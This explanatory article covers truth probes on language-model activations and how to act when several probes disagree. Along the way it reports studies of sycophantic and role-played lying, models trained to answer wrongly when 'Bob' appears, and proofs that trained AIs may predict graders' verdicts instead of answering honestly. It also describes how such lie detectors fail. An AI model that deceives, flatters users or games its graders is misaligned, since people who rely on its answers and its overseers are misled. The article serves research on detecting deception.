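# Averaging, worst-case and interval reports when truth probes disagree

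## Why several truth probes can pass the same checks and still disagree

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and outputs a probability that a statement is true. Researchers build them because what a model writes can differ from what it has learned. A chatbot may repeat a popular misconception, or drop a correct answer to please its user, while its activations still encode the correct answer. A reliable probe would let people recover that answer, even when they cannot check it themselves.

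Probes take little compute to train, so researchers can easily end up with several. Two probes may get every test question right and then give opposite answers to the next question, where nobody knows the correct answer. Each is a candidate truth feature, or "candidate" for short, meaning a direction or function of the activations that behaves like truth on every check so far.

### Activations, probes and Contrast-Consistent Search

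A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model common in this research, has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 entries, so a list can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A linear probe is a direction in that space along which true and false statements separate. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, build their probes in a typical way. They take the activations at a statement's last token, subtract the average over the training statements, multiply each entry by a weight and add up the results to get a score z. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability. The weights are learned from labelled statements, and together they form the "truth direction".

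This recipe needs labels, which people lack exactly where a probe would help most. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to do without them, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The researchers write each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations for both versions. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and do likewise for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. Then they search for a direction whose two probabilities, p(yes) and p(no), keep the sum of two penalties small across all the pairs:

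- consistency: [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²
- confidence: min{p(yes), p(no)}²

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" version of a question and 0.1 to the "No" version. Its consistency penalty is 0 and its confidence penalty is only 0.01. A probe that gives 0.9 to both versions has penalties of 0.64 and 0.81, respectively. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything has a consistency penalty of 0, so only its confidence penalty of 0.25 rules it out. To answer a question, the researchers average p(yes) and 1 − p(no).

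Even a perfect search can't determine which answers are true, because reversing every verdict of a consistent probe produces another probe with the same penalties. The method therefore separates answers into two clusters without identifying the true one. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test set and reported the more accurate one. Scored this way, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. These questions greatly reduced the accuracy of only one model, UnifiedQA, whose own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

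### How many truth-like features does a model have?

A feature can behave like truth under negation without being truth. Collin Burns wrote in 2022 that a future model that learns from human text would probably have at least two features that pass the consistency test, "what a human would say" and "what the model believes". These features agree on easy questions but differ where people are wrong or ignorant.

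Burns still argued that the list of truth-like features would be short. A model computes features that help it predict text, such as whether a statement is true or whether a typical person would call it true. It has little reason to compute for every input whether Bill Gates would call the statement true, because that rarely helps. One could then list the truth-like features by searching repeatedly, each time for a direction uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the model's belief should be on the list. Burns guessed that picking it out would take another 1 to 3 bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. Even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, did not seem very different to Burns.

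Burns's arithmetic is right. Trusted labels are the few true-or-false answers that people know to be correct, and a well-chosen one rules out half of the remaining candidates, so ten would be enough. But choosing them is hard, because a question separates two candidates only if they give different answers, and somebody has to know which answer is correct. If "what a human would say" and "what the model believes" differ only where humans err, humans will tend to mislabel the questions that could separate them. Burns suggested that on questions no human can answer, the human feature should be near 50/50 while the model's belief is confident. That helps when humans don't know the answer, but not when they are confidently wrong.

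In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) disputed an earlier step, the idea that few features would pass the consistency test. Any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, can be written as h = 1 if the question has it and h = 0 if it does not. A probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h incurs neither penalty. For a thousand questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such properties, so the penalties alone leave a thousand bits undetermined, whereas Burns had hoped for three. The proof does not show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that a search would find it. But it does mean that any narrowing has to come from something other than the penalties, such as which features are prominent in the activations.

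The prominent feature was sometimes irrelevant to the task. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and trained 50 CCS probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of them detected the inserted word perfectly. In a subtler experiment, the prompt described the outlook of a character called Alice. On the questions that this outlook affected, almost half of the probes learned to predict Alice's answer. These probes were trained on the same data with the same penalties and differed only in their random starting points.

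Farquhar and colleagues expected better methods to have the same trouble with features that represent what a simulated person knows. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) has since reported one such feature. Its probe for what people of a past era believed has a direction almost perpendicular to that of the truth probe.

### Evidence that several truth directions coexist

A series of studies from 2026 found that truth probes can pass the same checks and still disagree even when labels are available. Most of these studies score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means the probe does no better than guessing, and 0 means it ranks every false item above every true one.

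Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on one kind of truth and tested them on others, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Five sets of statements covered definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. Two further sets covered odder cases:

- *Sycophantic lying.* The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a fake biography in which the user claimed expertise and named an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted a lie. Cases in which it kept its original answer served as the comparison.
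- *Expectation-inverted lying.* The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then went against what the user expected, and the researchers counted it as the lie.

Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data, and probes trained on any of the five ordinary kinds transferred well to the other four. The same probes' scores fell to about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

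Yet one probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. So this model has a general truth direction, but training on a single domain fails to find it. Ying and colleagues trained a joint probe, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions were all perpendicular to one another, and each worked across the domains. After removing the shared directions, the researchers still found others that worked in a single domain and performed close to chance elsewhere.

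Perpendicular directions can still agree, because a feature that a model stores redundantly can be read in many ways. The domain-specific directions are a bigger problem, because each looks like truth when all the checks come from its own domain, and Burns's short list does not include them. The joint probe is the obvious choice, but it needed labelled sycophantic lies in its training data, and Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new types of deception.

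The ordinary angle between two probe directions predicted only moderately well how a probe would transfer (R² = 0.56). Weighting the angle by how much the test activations vary along each dimension made the prediction almost perfect (R² = 0.98). This weighted measure amounts to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, which anyone can compute without knowing which statements are true. It can show that two probes will disagree on new material, but not which of them is right.

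Seemingly technical choices, such as which layer to probe and how to word the prompt, can also produce probes that disagree. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on sentences of the same form, but those from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated sentences ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"). This reversal disappeared only in the middle layers. Putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement produced directions for simple facts that were nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones. Probes also failed to transfer on harder tasks, where one trained to check how many of two cities lie in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained for that task scored 0.82. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a similar case among published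 probes, in which a probe trained on "larger than" comparisons in a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07 on "smaller than".

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Lies* that many directions fit a training set when it has fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. Poulis and colleagues, for example, had 1,116 training sentences about cities and 4,096 weights to set.

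More data of the same kind would not always help, as a game described in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it, and the model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. On ally trials, the true bit is always the answer the game calls for, so a probe trained on them gets the same labels whichever of the two it is meant to detect. Jayabahu fitted two probes on ally trials under different system prompts. Both classified new ally trials without error, but on the same set of rival trials, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

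Adding more ally trials could not have exposed the bad probe. In related runs, probes also trained on correctly labelled rival trials reached 1.000, but someone monitoring a model that has never been caught deceiving has no such trials to label. The game is artificial, and because the prompt states the bit, the probes may be reading a stored copy of the prompt, but the problem of missing labels does not depend on that.

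von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran a test closer to ordinary use. They had three models answer factual questions both as a plain assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. Eight probes from earlier work then had to rank the correct answers above the false ones. At first each answer stood under the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers removed this shortcut by placing both answers under the character's prompt. They added three tests in which truth runs against something that usually accompanies it. In the likelihood test, the context makes the wrong answer the more probable continuation. In the persona-belief test, the model plays a character who privately holds the false belief. In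 the compliance test, the wrong answer obeys a formatting instruction and the right answer breaks it.

Three of the eight probes, and a new one that the researchers built, scored as follows on Llama 3.3 70B (AUROC):

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
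| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe: statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The three older probes score within 0.007 of one another on separate prompts, which is too close to choose between them. The new probe does much better because its training data include questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer, which breaks the link between truth and obedience. This is real progress, but it removes only the confusions that someone thought to test for. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three special tests and still scored 0.171 under the shared character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that more confounding factors probably remain to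 be found.

### Abstaining and its alternatives

The usual response to a disagreement is to abstain, which means giving no verdict and passing the question to a person or a fallback. The answer is "true" or "false" only when every candidate gives that same answer.

Giving a verdict only when all the candidate probes agree, and abstaining otherwise, is a natural default because it needs only one assumption, that at least one candidate tracks the truth. If that holds, a unanimous verdict is correct, and nobody needs to know which candidate tracks the truth or how likely each one is to be right. Jayabahu's two probes would disagree on most rival trials, so the rule would abstain on those. If the assumption fails, a unanimous verdict can be wrong. On equations with three arithmetic operations, one of the probes that Poulis and colleagues trained scored only 0.59 on its own task, and agreement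 among several probes of that quality would be little evidence that a verdict is correct.

Abstaining whenever the candidate probes disagree leaves some questions unanswered. Each added candidate can only make unanimity rarer, and a single bad one that passes the checks can block an answer however many good ones agree on it. Worse, the blocked questions are the ones people wanted a probe for, where human opinion differs from the model's information. The person who receives such a question may have no better way to answer it. Abstaining on any disagreement also ignores how evenly the probes are split and how much the question matters.

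People also can't expect to find one probe good enough to replace the rest. Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors on four models, with cutoffs strict enough to flag just 1% of honest answers, and no detector caught half of the lies on any model.

One alternative is to average the candidates' probabilities, using weights that sum to one. Simpler candidates could get more weight, though whether truth is the simplest candidate is an open question. The second is the worst-case rule, which chooses the action whose greatest expected loss across the candidates is smallest. The third is to report the range, from the smallest to the largest probability that any candidate gives the statement, and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

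## Preparing the candidates and writing down the costs

Suppose a company has to decide whether to deploy a software patch that a language model has reviewed. Three candidate probes use the model's activations to estimate the probability that the claim "this software patch is safe" is true. A returns 0.95, B returns 0.10 and C returns 0.80. Averaging, the worst-case rule and the range can all mislead if these numbers are not comparable. B may be a good probe with its true and false labels swapped. A may be overconfident, so that claims it scores at 0.95 are true only 75% of the time. A and C may both measure the same feature.

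*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) found that probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classify statements as true or false when they are neither, such as one that places an invented city in an invented country. "Safe" should therefore name a claim that will turn out true or false, for example that the patch causes no outage and opens no security hole within 30 days. A definition like that also lets people label past patches, which the steps below require.

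### Fixing the sign

A probe trained with labels learns from them which side of its direction is true. A CCS probe can get the sides backwards, because it is trained without labels and replacing each probability p with 1 − p leaves its penalties unchanged. If B were a CCS probe with the wrong sign, its 0.10 should be 0.90, and most of the disagreement would disappear.

The usual remedy is to use a few trusted labels. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, score each unsupervised probe on a labelled validation set and reverse its weights if its AUROC is below 0.5. Burns and colleagues also describe a method that needs no labels. Joining a statement from each of the probe's two clusters with "and" produces a conjunction that must be false, because one of the statements is false. The cluster in which the probe places these conjunctions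 is therefore the false one. This method requires the probe to work on conjunctions as well as simple statements, so trusted labels are safer when they are available.

A handful of labels can still give the wrong sign if the probe is weak. A probe that is right 70% of the time, which is about the average for CCS, has about an 8% chance of getting most of 11 independent labelled examples wrong. With 21 examples, the chance falls below 3%. The examples should also resemble the questions the probe will face, since some probes rank statements correctly in one setting and in reverse in another, as Poulis and colleagues found with negated sentences.

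Choosing a probe's sign also inflates its score on the labels used to choose it. The better of the two signs will score at least 0.5 on those labels, even if the probe is worthless. Mallen and colleagues checked how much this matters by drawing ten million probes with random weights and fixing only their signs, and found that reasonably accurate ones were fairly common. Candidates should therefore be selected using labels that played no part in choosing their signs. Even the correct sign can't fix a probe that detects something other than truth. The probes that detected "Banana" in the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues would have detected it with either sign.

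### Turning scores into probabilities

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the statements to which it gives 0.80 are true. An output between 0 and 1 need not be calibrated. Many probes compute a distance from a dividing plane, and the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number z to a value in that range. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a score of 0.5 from such a probe could mean that the model is unsure, or that the probe cannot separate true statements from false ones at all.

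The standard repair is to fit a correction on trusted labels that nobody used to train the probe. Platt scaling fits a correction with two parameters. In the version given in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), it works on the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The fitting procedure chooses the values of a and b that make the observed labels most probable. If the probe is already calibrated, the best values are a = 1 and b = 0, which leave its scores unchanged. If the probe is overconfident, a is below 1. For example, with a = 0.5 and b = 0, a score of 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1) becomes 0.91 (odds of about 10 to 1). A negative a reverses the probe, so the same fit can determine whether a high score means true or false.

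Isotonic regression makes fewer assumptions, requiring only that a higher score never receives a lower probability. It sorts the labelled statements by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the fraction of true statements falls as the score rises. Suppose five statements, from the lowest score to the highest, are false, true, false, true and true. The second and third are out of order, so the method merges them and gives both a probability of 0.5. The five probabilities are then 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Any new statement that scores as high as the top two now gets a probability of 1, based on only two labels. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) warns that isotonic regression has no built-in safeguard against such small groups. This matters for decisions because at a probability of 1 even the most dangerous action has an expected loss of zero.

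People with few labels can reuse them through cross-fitting. They divide the labels into, say, ten parts, fit the correction on nine and apply it to the tenth, and repeat this until each part has been held out once. They can then measure calibration on all the labels without testing any correction on the data used to fit it.

### How well calibrated truth probes are

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins and, in each bin, take the gap between the average probability and the fraction of statements that are true. They then average the gaps, usually giving fuller bins more weight. An error of zero is perfect, and by convention a probe with an error below 0.05 counts as well calibrated.

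Early results were encouraging. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and found that the probes were well calibrated on new questions from their training dataset. GPT-J's own stated answers were poorly calibrated on two of the three datasets.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, got much worse results with medical exam questions. They trained probes on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on four styles of writing, from textbook prose to clinical shorthand. The average calibration error of the raw scores was 0.341. Platt scaling, fitted on about 100 statements, reduced it to 0.135. Isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted such a small sample. Even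 after Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style still had an error above 0.05.

A larger training set helps. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe on 10,000 trivia questions to predict whether the answer that Qwen3-14B was about to give was correct. This is a slightly different task from judging a given statement, but the calibration problem is the same. They then applied the probe to other question sets without refitting it:

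| Test questions | Model's accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (same source as the training data) | 0.729 | 0.015 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.014 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.078 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.705 |
| MATH-500 | 0.944 | 0.398 | 0.864 |

Calibration carried over almost perfectly to EntityQuestions, even though the model got far fewer of those questions right. On SimpleQA the calibration error was modest in absolute terms but larger than the share of questions the model answered correctly. On the mathematics problems the probe still ranked right answers above wrong ones quite well, but its probabilities were far too low. A good AUROC does not show that a probe is calibrated, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

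Other studies give a similarly mixed picture. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an error of 0.044 for a probe on a forecasting model, and only 0.064 on sports questions outside its training data. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that probes on models that grade other models' answers tend to give cautious estimates, which helps on hard tasks but can hurt on easy ones. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on simple factual statements and applied them to exam and trivia questions. Worked examples in the prompt generally made the probes more accurate, but improved calibration only for a probe with Platt scaling on trivia. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that with a small set of labels (600 training examples per subject), linear probes had lower calibration errors than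 small neural networks.

### Why calibration on easy questions may not last

Trusted labels mostly come from questions that people find easy, but the company wants answers to hard ones. A correction fitted on easy questions is based on how often statements with a given score were true for those questions, and that frequency can be different for hard questions.

The share of true statements affects what a probe's score means. By Bayes' rule, if this share changes and the probe's scores for true statements and for false ones stay the same, the odds at every score should shift by the same factor. Qwen3-14B was right on 72.9% of the trivia questions and 94.4% of the mathematics problems, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 6.3. If nothing else had changed, a score of 0.5 on a mathematics problem should have corresponded to a probability of about 0.86 that the answer was correct.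 On hard questions the shift can go the other way, so that a high score overstates this probability.

The other is how well the score separates true statements from false ones. If true and false statements on a hard topic produce more similar activations, the same score is weaker evidence, and the correct probability lies closer to the overall share of true statements. Difficulty can also greatly affect the accuracy of a language model's own confidence. In *DERELAB* (2026), a test of multi-step reasoning, Gemma-4-31B had a Brier score (the average squared gap between probability and outcome) near zero on long but easy chains of reasoning and 0.201 on long, hard ones. Always answering 0.5 would give a score of 0.25.

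Mallen and colleagues tested whether probes trained on easy questions work on hard ones, using models that they had trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained the probes on the easiest quarter of truthful examples and tested them on the hardest quarter of untruthful ones. The best method recovered 75% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful behaviour. So a probe's ranking can stay fairly accurate on harder questions, but AUROC does not measure whether its probabilities do.

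Another problem is that a candidate can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on disputed questions, even when those questions are no harder than the rest. Suppose A gave 0.95 to 1,000 past statements, of which 950 were true, and B gave 0.10 to 20 of those 1,000. A would be perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 even if all 20 were false. When A gives a group of statements 0.95 and B gives them 0.10, the scores are 0.85 apart, so at least one candidate must be off by 0.425 or more from the fraction of those statements that is true.

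Xi and colleagues found that a probe can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated on one group of answers. On multiple-choice questions, a probe for Qwen3-14B had a calibration error of 0.030. But where the model chose the same wrong answer however the researchers ordered the options, the probe's average probability was still 0.67, although at most 7% of these answers were correct. A user would most want a probe to catch these confident mistakes. If the company has any trusted labels for statements on which its candidates disagreed, it should check calibration on those statements separately.

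### Finding near-duplicates

An equal-weight average counts a feature twice if it appears twice among the candidates. The average of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.80 is 0.62. Adding a copy of A (0.95) raises it to 0.70, and adding a copy of B (0.10) instead lowers it to 0.49, although neither copy brings new information. In both cases the minimum stays at 0.10 and the range stays at 0.10 to 0.95.

Duplicates arise easily when researchers train the same kind of probe many times, as Farquhar and colleagues did with 50 probes in their Alice experiment. Averaging those probes equally would weight each feature by how often the search found it, which is a poor guide to how likely that feature is to represent truth.

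The angle between two probes is not a reliable test for copies, because even perpendicular directions can agree. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used three methods to find a direction that predicts whether a model will follow its developer's instructions or its user's when the two conflict. All three directions separated the cases well, with peak balanced accuracies from 0.81 to 0.97. Yet the average cosine similarity between pairs of directions was only 0.02 to 0.30, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

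It is better to compare the probes' outputs. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) suggests measuring how often two CCS probes agree on test questions. The choice of questions matters because all good candidates agree on easy statements, which makes them look like copies. The company should use unlabelled claims like those it will have to judge, such as descriptions of recent patches, and compare the calibrated probabilities. It can then keep one candidate from each group whose probabilities stay close together, or let the group share a single vote.

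Near-copies need more care than exact ones, even for rules that use only the extremes. A noisy copy of B could lower the minimum from 0.10 to 0.06. With dozens of such copies, the range would widen just because someone had trained more probes.

### The loss table

Calibrated probabilities are not enough to choose an action, because some mistakes are worse than others. A loss table lists the loss from each action in each case. If the company deploys an unsafe patch, it loses 100, in whatever unit it uses. If it holds back a safe one, it loses 10, perhaps because a known bug stays unfixed for longer. If it escalates the decision to a person, it loses 8 whether or not the patch is safe.

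| Action | Patch is safe | Patch is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | 100 |
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Escalate | 8 | 8 |

Escalation belongs in the table because it carries a loss like any other action. Its flat loss of 8 has to cover the reviewer's time, the delay and the reviewer's mistakes. If the 8 covered only time and delay, and the reviewer approved 2% of unsafe patches, the average loss from escalating an unsafe patch would be 10.

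Let p be the probability that the patch is safe. Deploying loses 100 with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is 100(1 − p). Holding back loses 10 with probability p, so its expected loss is 10p. The two are equal when 100 − 100p = 10p, which gives p = 100/110, or about 0.909. If the company had only these two actions, it should deploy above this probability and hold back below it. A cutoff of 0.5 would be right only if both mistakes led to equal losses.

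The company should escalate when p is between 0.80 and 0.92. Above 0.92, deploying has a lower expected loss than escalating because 100(1 − p) is less than 8. Below 0.80, holding back has a lower expected loss than escalating because 10p is less than 8. At the break-even point between deploying and holding back, both have an expected loss of about 9.09, so a company relying on a single probability should never call a reviewer who costs more than that.

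We can now calculate each action's expected loss from each candidate's probability. The table also shows two sets of weights for later use. The moderate weights spread trust over all three candidates, while the steep weights put nearly all of it on A.

| Candidate | Probability of "safe" | Deploy | Hold back | Escalate | Moderate weight | Steep weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 5 | 9.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
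| B | 0.10 | 90 | 1 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.80 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Calibration matters here because A's 0.95 is only 0.03 above the point where escalation becomes better than deployment. The probe that Xi and colleagues tested had errors more than twice that size on three of the five question sets. In the Platt scaling example, the overconfident probe's raw 0.99 would have supported deployment, but its corrected 0.91 would have supported escalation. B's probability, however, would have to rise by 0.70 before holding back stopped being the best action.

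Confirming a figure like A's takes many labels. The company would need about 200 trusted labels on statements scored near 0.95 to show, with a margin of two standard errors, that more than 92% of such statements are true. Ten well-chosen labels may be enough to pick one candidate out of a thousand, but they are too few to establish a difference of 0.03.

### Checking whether the disagreement matters

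The last step before choosing a rule is to check whether one action has the smallest expected loss for every candidate. If one does, the company can take it, because averaging with any weights and the worst-case rule would both lead to that action. The company only needs to check the smallest and largest probabilities. Each action's expected loss is a straight-line function of p, so an action that is best at both ends is also best everywhere between them.

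This check compares the best action under each candidate, so its result can differ from a comparison of "true" and "false" verdicts. Candidates at 0.10, 0.45 and 0.75 fall on both sides of 0.5, so a company that abstains whenever verdicts differ would call in a reviewer. But all three are below 0.80, so holding back is best for each. Candidates at 0.85 and 0.95 both have the verdict "true", but escalation is best at 0.85 and deployment is best at 0.95.

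If all the candidates miss the same danger, they can all favour deployment and be wrong. The check shows that the remaining disagreement is harmless, provided the right probability lies within the range.

For the patch, the best action depends on which candidate the company uses. Under A, deploying has the lowest expected loss, at 5, compared with 8 for escalating and 9.5 for holding back. Under B, holding back has the lowest, at 1, compared with 8 for escalating and 90 for deploying. Under C, holding back and escalating tie for the lowest at 8. The company therefore needs a rule for acting on all three candidates.

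## Averaging the candidates by simplicity and fit

Bayesian model averaging is the standard statistical method for combining several models into one prediction. Each candidate's weight depends on how plausible it seemed before anyone looked at the trusted labels and on how well it fits those labels. The company treats the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities as its credence, or degree of belief, that the patch is safe. It then takes the action with the smallest expected loss.

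### How to calculate the weights

If candidate k gives a claim the probability pₖ of being true, the averaged probability is

P(true) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

and the weight of each candidate is

wₖ = (priorₖ × likelihoodₖ) / (the sum of prior × likelihood over all the candidates)

The likelihood measures fit. To calculate it, the company takes the probability that the candidate gave to the correct answer on each trusted label and multiplies these probabilities together. A candidate that gives 0.95 to the correct answer on ten labels has a likelihood of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. One that gives 0.80 to the same answers has a likelihood of about 0.11. If their priors are equal, their weights are 0.85 and 0.15. As with calibration, the labels should not have been used to train the probes.

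For the patch, the moderate weights give an average of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.665. At that probability, deploying has an expected loss of 33.5, escalating 8 and holding back 6.65, so the company should hold the patch back. The steep weights of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 give an average of 0.9315. At that probability, deploying has an expected loss of 6.85, escalating 8 and holding back 9.315, so the company should deploy.

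The main argument for averaging is that picking the best candidate and ignoring the rest makes people overconfident. According to *Bayesian Model Averaging*, an overview of the method, analysts who do this make riskier decisions than they think. If the company relied on A alone, it would expect to lose 5 by deploying, but under the moderate weights the expected loss is 33.5. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, note that averaging is optimal when one of the candidates is the true model and the prior is correct. Both conditions are doubtful for truth probes.

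### Why the prior decides between equally good candidates

Dividing A's weight by B's removes the sum at the bottom of the formula:

w(A) / w(B) = [prior(A) / prior(B)] × [likelihood(A) / likelihood(B)]

The remaining candidates have passed every check. If A and B give the same probabilities on all the trusted labels, their likelihoods are equal, so the ratio of their weights equals the ratio of their priors. More labels on which they agree would not change that ratio.

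So the decision depends on a number that the company cannot get from its data. Deploying is the best action only if the average is above 0.92. Even if C had no weight, B's weight would have to be below about 3.5%, which means trusting A at least 27 times as much as B. The steep weights meet that condition with a ratio of 48.5 to 1, but the moderate weights, at 1.7 to 1, do not.

A label on which the candidates disagree is far more informative. Suppose the company finds an earlier patch that received the same three scores and turned out to be unsafe. A gave that outcome a probability of only 0.05 and B gave it 0.90, so B's weight relative to A's rises by a factor of 18. The average for the new patch drops to 0.25 under the moderate weights and 0.72 under the steep ones, and holding back is best under both. If the earlier patch had been safe, the average under the moderate weights would have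 been 0.88, and the company should have escalated.

Wrong labels can do more damage than too few labels. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, an online discussion of how to train models to answer honestly, raises the possibility that predictable errors in training data could make predicting human answers fit the data better than answering honestly. Suppose people mislabelled six of 200 claims. A candidate for "what a human would say" gives each of the six wrong labels a probability of 0.95, and a candidate for truth gives each of them 0.05. If the two agree on everything else, the likelihood favours the human candidate by 19⁶, or about 47 million to 1. The formula would then give almost all the weight to the wrong candidate because of errors in 3% of the labels.

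Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved two results about training an AI to answer questions. If the people or systems that grade its answers make mistakes that the AI can learn, every fully capable AI ends up predicting the grader's verdict instead of answering honestly. If the grader makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an AI that predicts verdicts, so correct feedback alone can't solve the problem. This second result applies to training methods that are indifferent between equally capable AIs. A prior is one way to avoid that indifference, so the theorem leaves open whether a good prior could solve the problem.

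### Priors from description length

The usual proposal is to prefer simple candidates. A description-length prior makes this preference exact. It sets each candidate's prior in proportion to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of the candidate's shortest description, so each extra bit halves the prior. In the patch example, the steep weights correspond to A's description being 5.6 bits shorter than B's, and the moderate weights to a difference of 0.7 bits.

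Those differences are tiny next to the length of a probe. A linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, so at 8 bits each it takes 32,768 bits to write down. A sparse probe that uses only 50 of those entries needs 12 bits to name each entry and 8 to give its weight, or 1,000 bits in all. The prior would favour the sparse probe by a factor of 2 to the power of 31,768, and no realistic number of labels could overcome that. But two ordinary linear probes of the same size have the same length under this scheme, so their priors are equal. A description-length prior therefore tends either to determine the choice of probe regardless of the labels or to have no effect on it.

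The description lengths also depend on the language used. If one language has a short name for "what the typical person believes" and another needs a full definition, the same candidate is many bits longer in the second. For long descriptions the difference is relatively small, because a translation manual of fixed length can convert one language to the other. But the manual can easily be longer than 5 bits, and a difference of 5 bits is enough to change what the company does with its patch. People can flatten the prior by dividing every length by a constant, but they would then have to choose the constant.

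Other seemingly harmless choices can also affect the weights. Yao and colleagues describe a model with one unknown parameter, whose value probably lies between −1 and 1. An analyst might use a bell curve of width 10, 100 or 1,000 as the prior for this parameter. All three curves are nearly flat between −1 and 1, so they lead to similar estimates. But compared with a width of 10, widths of 100 and 1,000 divide the model's weight by about 10 and 100, because they spread the prior over more values that fit badly. The company can avoid this problem by scoring finished probes, whose parameters are fixed, on fresh labels.

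### Is truth the simplest candidate?

A simplicity prior helps only if truth is simpler than its rivals. Paul Christiano, founder of the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, discussed this with Collin Burns in 2022. Christiano argued that if a model represents truth as a direction in its activations, reading off that direction is much simpler than almost any way of calculating answers that merely look true. He also thought that unsupervised methods such as CCS depend on this simplicity about as much as supervised ones do. Burns replied that simplicity was only one of the properties that could single out the truth, and he hoped to find enough others to identify it without human labels.

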